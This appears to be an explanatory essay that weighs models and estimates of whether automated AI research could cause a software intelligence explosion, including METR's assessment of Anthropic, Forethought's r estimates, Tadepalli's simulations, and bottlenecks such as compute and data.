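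Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's own work, while research effort includes experiments. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised productivity by a factor of 1.3 and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the return per point rose from 3% to 14%. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return is probably increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

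### What METR's assessment might change

The 9% estimate is from September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In the October polls, which METR considers very weak evidence, staff reported about twice the benefit they had seen with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had also doubled, the return would exceed the threshold as long as the models were less than 4.5 ECI points apart. But Greenblatt's formula implies that doubling labour raises effort only 1.46-fold, so the gap would have to be less than 2.5 points.

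METR's main finding, that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, is better evidence that AI helps, but it does not show that the company has crossed the threshold. At 9% per point, the loop has 60% of the strength needed to cross it. Each 1% of progress then leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Such a loop could eventually make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as growth in staff and chips alone would, and then hold that pace, so Anthropic's pace could have doubled whether or not it has crossed the threshold.

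The doubling is also uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on METR's tests of public models, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

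Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to research productivity, which could test the condition more directly. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same staff and chips. At the threshold, productivity would differ by about 15% between models one point apart, which would be hard to detect, but by a factor of about 4.7 between models ten points apart.

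### Forethought: doubling the number of AI researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a laboratory where AI already does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, so doubling the AI's efficiency doubles the AI workforce. Progress speeds up only if r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1. This r is the same ratio as before, λ ÷ (1 − φ).

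Tadepalli collected the published values of r, including two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Source and data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, several fields of AI | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
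| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but growth in compute may have inflated them, and most of the ranges include values below 1.

Crowding affects how quickly progress speeds up, even if r stays the same. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training them and four for running them. The table shows how long the fifth doubling after full automation would take if the first took six months.

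| r | Fifth doubling without crowding (λ = 1) | Fifth doubling at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 7.9 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 5 months |
| 1.9 | 1.6 months | 3.6 months |

At r = 1.2 and λ = 0.4, progress speeds up, but after two years most people would hardly call it an explosion. At r = 1.9 without crowding, progress is nearly four times as fast by the fifth doubling. Crowding would also reduce the initial jump when millions of AI researchers first start work. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

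The model counts skill at choosing experiments as part of research effort, so better taste has the same effect as hiring more people. This is convenient for estimating r from history, when taste and staff numbers changed together, but less useful for predicting what happens if AI supplies a great deal of labour long before it has good judgement.

### AI Futures: more experiments and better ones

The AI Futures Model treats automated coding and research taste separately. Automated coding lets labs run more experiments, but the supply of chips soon limits how many. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable without requiring extra chips for testing.

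Suppose automated coding lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments, and its AI system chooses them with the judgement of the best researcher in a thousand. In the model, that judgement is worth 3.7 times the median. If the system replaces median judgement, the laboratory gets 7.4 times as much from its experiments. Only the doubling depends on spare computing capacity.

Once coding is automated, the forecast probably depends most on the assumption about how far taste can improve beyond the human range. The best of a thousand people is about three standard deviations above the median. If each further three standard deviations multiplied value by 3.7 again, a system six standard deviations above the median would be worth about 14 median researchers, and one at nine about 50. The modellers include a limit on taste that eventually flattens this curve, but nobody has observed a researcher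 anywhere near that limit.

Small disagreements about the value of the best human researchers lead to large disagreements about the value of AI systems that surpass them. If the best researcher in a thousand is worth 2.5 times the median researcher, a system nine standard deviations above the median is worth 16 times the median, but if the best researcher is worth five times the median, the system is worth 125 times. The modellers' small survey does not cover ability that far above the median.

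The theory of selection gives some reason to doubt the higher figures. When only one idea from a fixed list can be tested, a perfect judge gains at most 3.3 times as much as a judge with ρ = 0.3. Most of a fiftyfold improvement would therefore have to come from thinking of better experiments or learning more from each result.

The model also uses the same parallelisation penalty for people and AI systems, although one of its authors agrees that the penalties should ideally differ. A higher λ for well-coordinated AI copies would raise the forecast pace of progress, and a lower λ for copies that think alike would reduce it.

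### Separating efficiency from capability

In the Jones equation, adding more researchers can make up for any shortage of talent. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so his October 2026 model splits research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI work each chip supplies on those tasks.

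A software explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory has abundant AI labour but must wait for people to do the tasks AI cannot yet do. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of the 96 tasks METR uses. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. If people do half the work today, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute.

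As with r, progress on each side has to outpace the growth in research effort, so each of these ratios must be above 1.

| Ratio | Baseline | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. The efficiency and capability ratios were both above 1 in 49% of them. Only the efficiency ratio fell short in 37%, only the capability ratio in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

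Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The baseline efficiency ratio is so close to 1 that counting research effort differently changes the answer. Tadepalli measures effort by staff, which grows about 2.4-fold a year. If effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume when they also count chips, the ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.84.

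The elasticity of substitution (σ) accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty, although Tadepalli allows values from 0 to 0.83. But his σ describes how research tasks combine, and his model has no limit on chips for experiments. Leaving out that limit makes an explosion look more likely than it should, and he acknowledges that it could be one of the biggest obstacles. He also leaves out AI systems with better taste than any person, except as a gain in efficiency on a task that AI can already do. This omission could make an explosion look less likely than it should.

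### A laboratory that gains 15 points a year

This example illustrates how much the answer depends on substitution and crowding, and is not a forecast. In it, a laboratory gains 15 ECI points a year, and AI agents then raise its research labour tenfold while its compute for experiments stays fixed. With equal weights on labour and compute, research effort rises by a factor of 1 to 4.6, depending on σ. The first three columns of results are calculated as if all 15 points came from research.

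| σ | Rise in research effort | Points a year without crowding | At λ = 0.6 | At λ = 0.4 | At λ = 0.4, if half the points come from larger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 27 | 21 | 19 | 17 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 48 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 69 | 37 | 28 | 21 |

The last column is probably the most realistic about where the points come from. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points a year, and the usual four- to fivefold growth in training compute adds 9 or 10. Extra researchers speed up only the algorithmic gains, so even if labour and compute are strong substitutes, ten times the labour raises the laboratory's pace by about 40%.

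That gain would also fade, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. In the row with σ = 1 and λ = 0.4, the laboratory would lose about half of the extra speed within 13 months if r were 1 and research effort afterwards went back to tripling every year.

The laboratory would keep accelerating only if its better models supplied ever more research effort. At the threshold of 15% per point, each 15 points of progress would have to raise effort tenfold, and none of the rows comes close to that. To raise effort tenfold with compute for experiments still fixed, labour would have to rise 25-fold at σ = 2.58 and 100-fold at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, extra labour can never more than double research effort, so the loop eventually stalls however many agents the laboratory runs.

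### Why progress could be fast

One reason to expect fast progress is that a laboratory can put a new model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with full automation, today's efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

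Better algorithms may also relieve the shortage of compute. Forethought argues that as efficiency improves, a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips and finish its training runs sooner. If efficiency doubles, it can test twice as many models of a given ability. This helps less if the laboratory uses the gain to build a more capable model, which then needs larger experiments. Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small tests.

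Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. The fuller version of the condition adds the strength of these economic loops to that of the algorithmic loop. If the algorithmic loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops have to supply only a little more than 0.4 for progress to feed itself. The economic loops are slower, though, because chips and data centres take time to build.

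### Why it could be slow

Training compute may not keep growing four- or fivefold a year. If growth fell to twofold, compute would add about 4.5 ECI points a year instead of 9 or 10. Algorithms would then have to improve about 1.7 times as fast to keep overall progress at the same pace, so AI could speed up research considerably without models visibly improving any faster. Limited power, limited capital and local opposition could slow the growth of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that Americans' objections led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

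Slower growth in compute would hold back AI progress more if new algorithms work only at large scale, as some of the biggest past improvements did. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by compute or efficiency, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising efficiency to 1,000 changes nothing until the laboratory has more compute, so even a million AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms that would not be usable until then.

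Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose two parts of training each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that part by 90% lowers the total to 55% of the original, and making it free lowers the total to 50%. Efficiency might improve rapidly for a few months, but it could never more than double. Some methods also have limits of their own, such as software that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can at most become twice as efficient.

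Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. AI systems can generate training problems in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but biology depends on slower real-world experiments. An acceleration might therefore be obvious in coding benchmarks and hard to see elsewhere. Because AI research consists largely of coding and measurable experiments, the loop could continue for some time without much effect on the wider economy.

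The forecasts differ largely in how long each obstacle lasts. If a laboratory doubled its pace and then ran short of compute, its progress would look much like the fast forecasts for a year or two but match the slow ones in the long run.

### How forecasters reacted to METR

Before METR's assessment, forecasters considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 8%. The ECI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so METR's central estimate for Anthropic corresponds to a doubling of that growth rate, with a tripling at the edge of the plausible range. The 8% estimate seems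 low given these results, although one company's results would not settle a forecast about the field.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the assessment METR published on 5 November 2026 led many people to expect automated AI research sooner. He changed his own view only slightly because he already expected something similar. He thinks progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could run into a bottleneck.

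Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its AI research Claude leads. He concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Chan and colleagues put the published share at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 50% in January 2027 and 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve passes 50% by about October 2026. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first.

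Sam McCandlish of Anthropic was more cautious about the present. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further. These reactions came within days of the assessment and are individual judgements, not new surveys or recalibrated models. METR was unsure about the bottlenecks, so forecasters who revised their forecasts substantially because of its report may have to revise them again.
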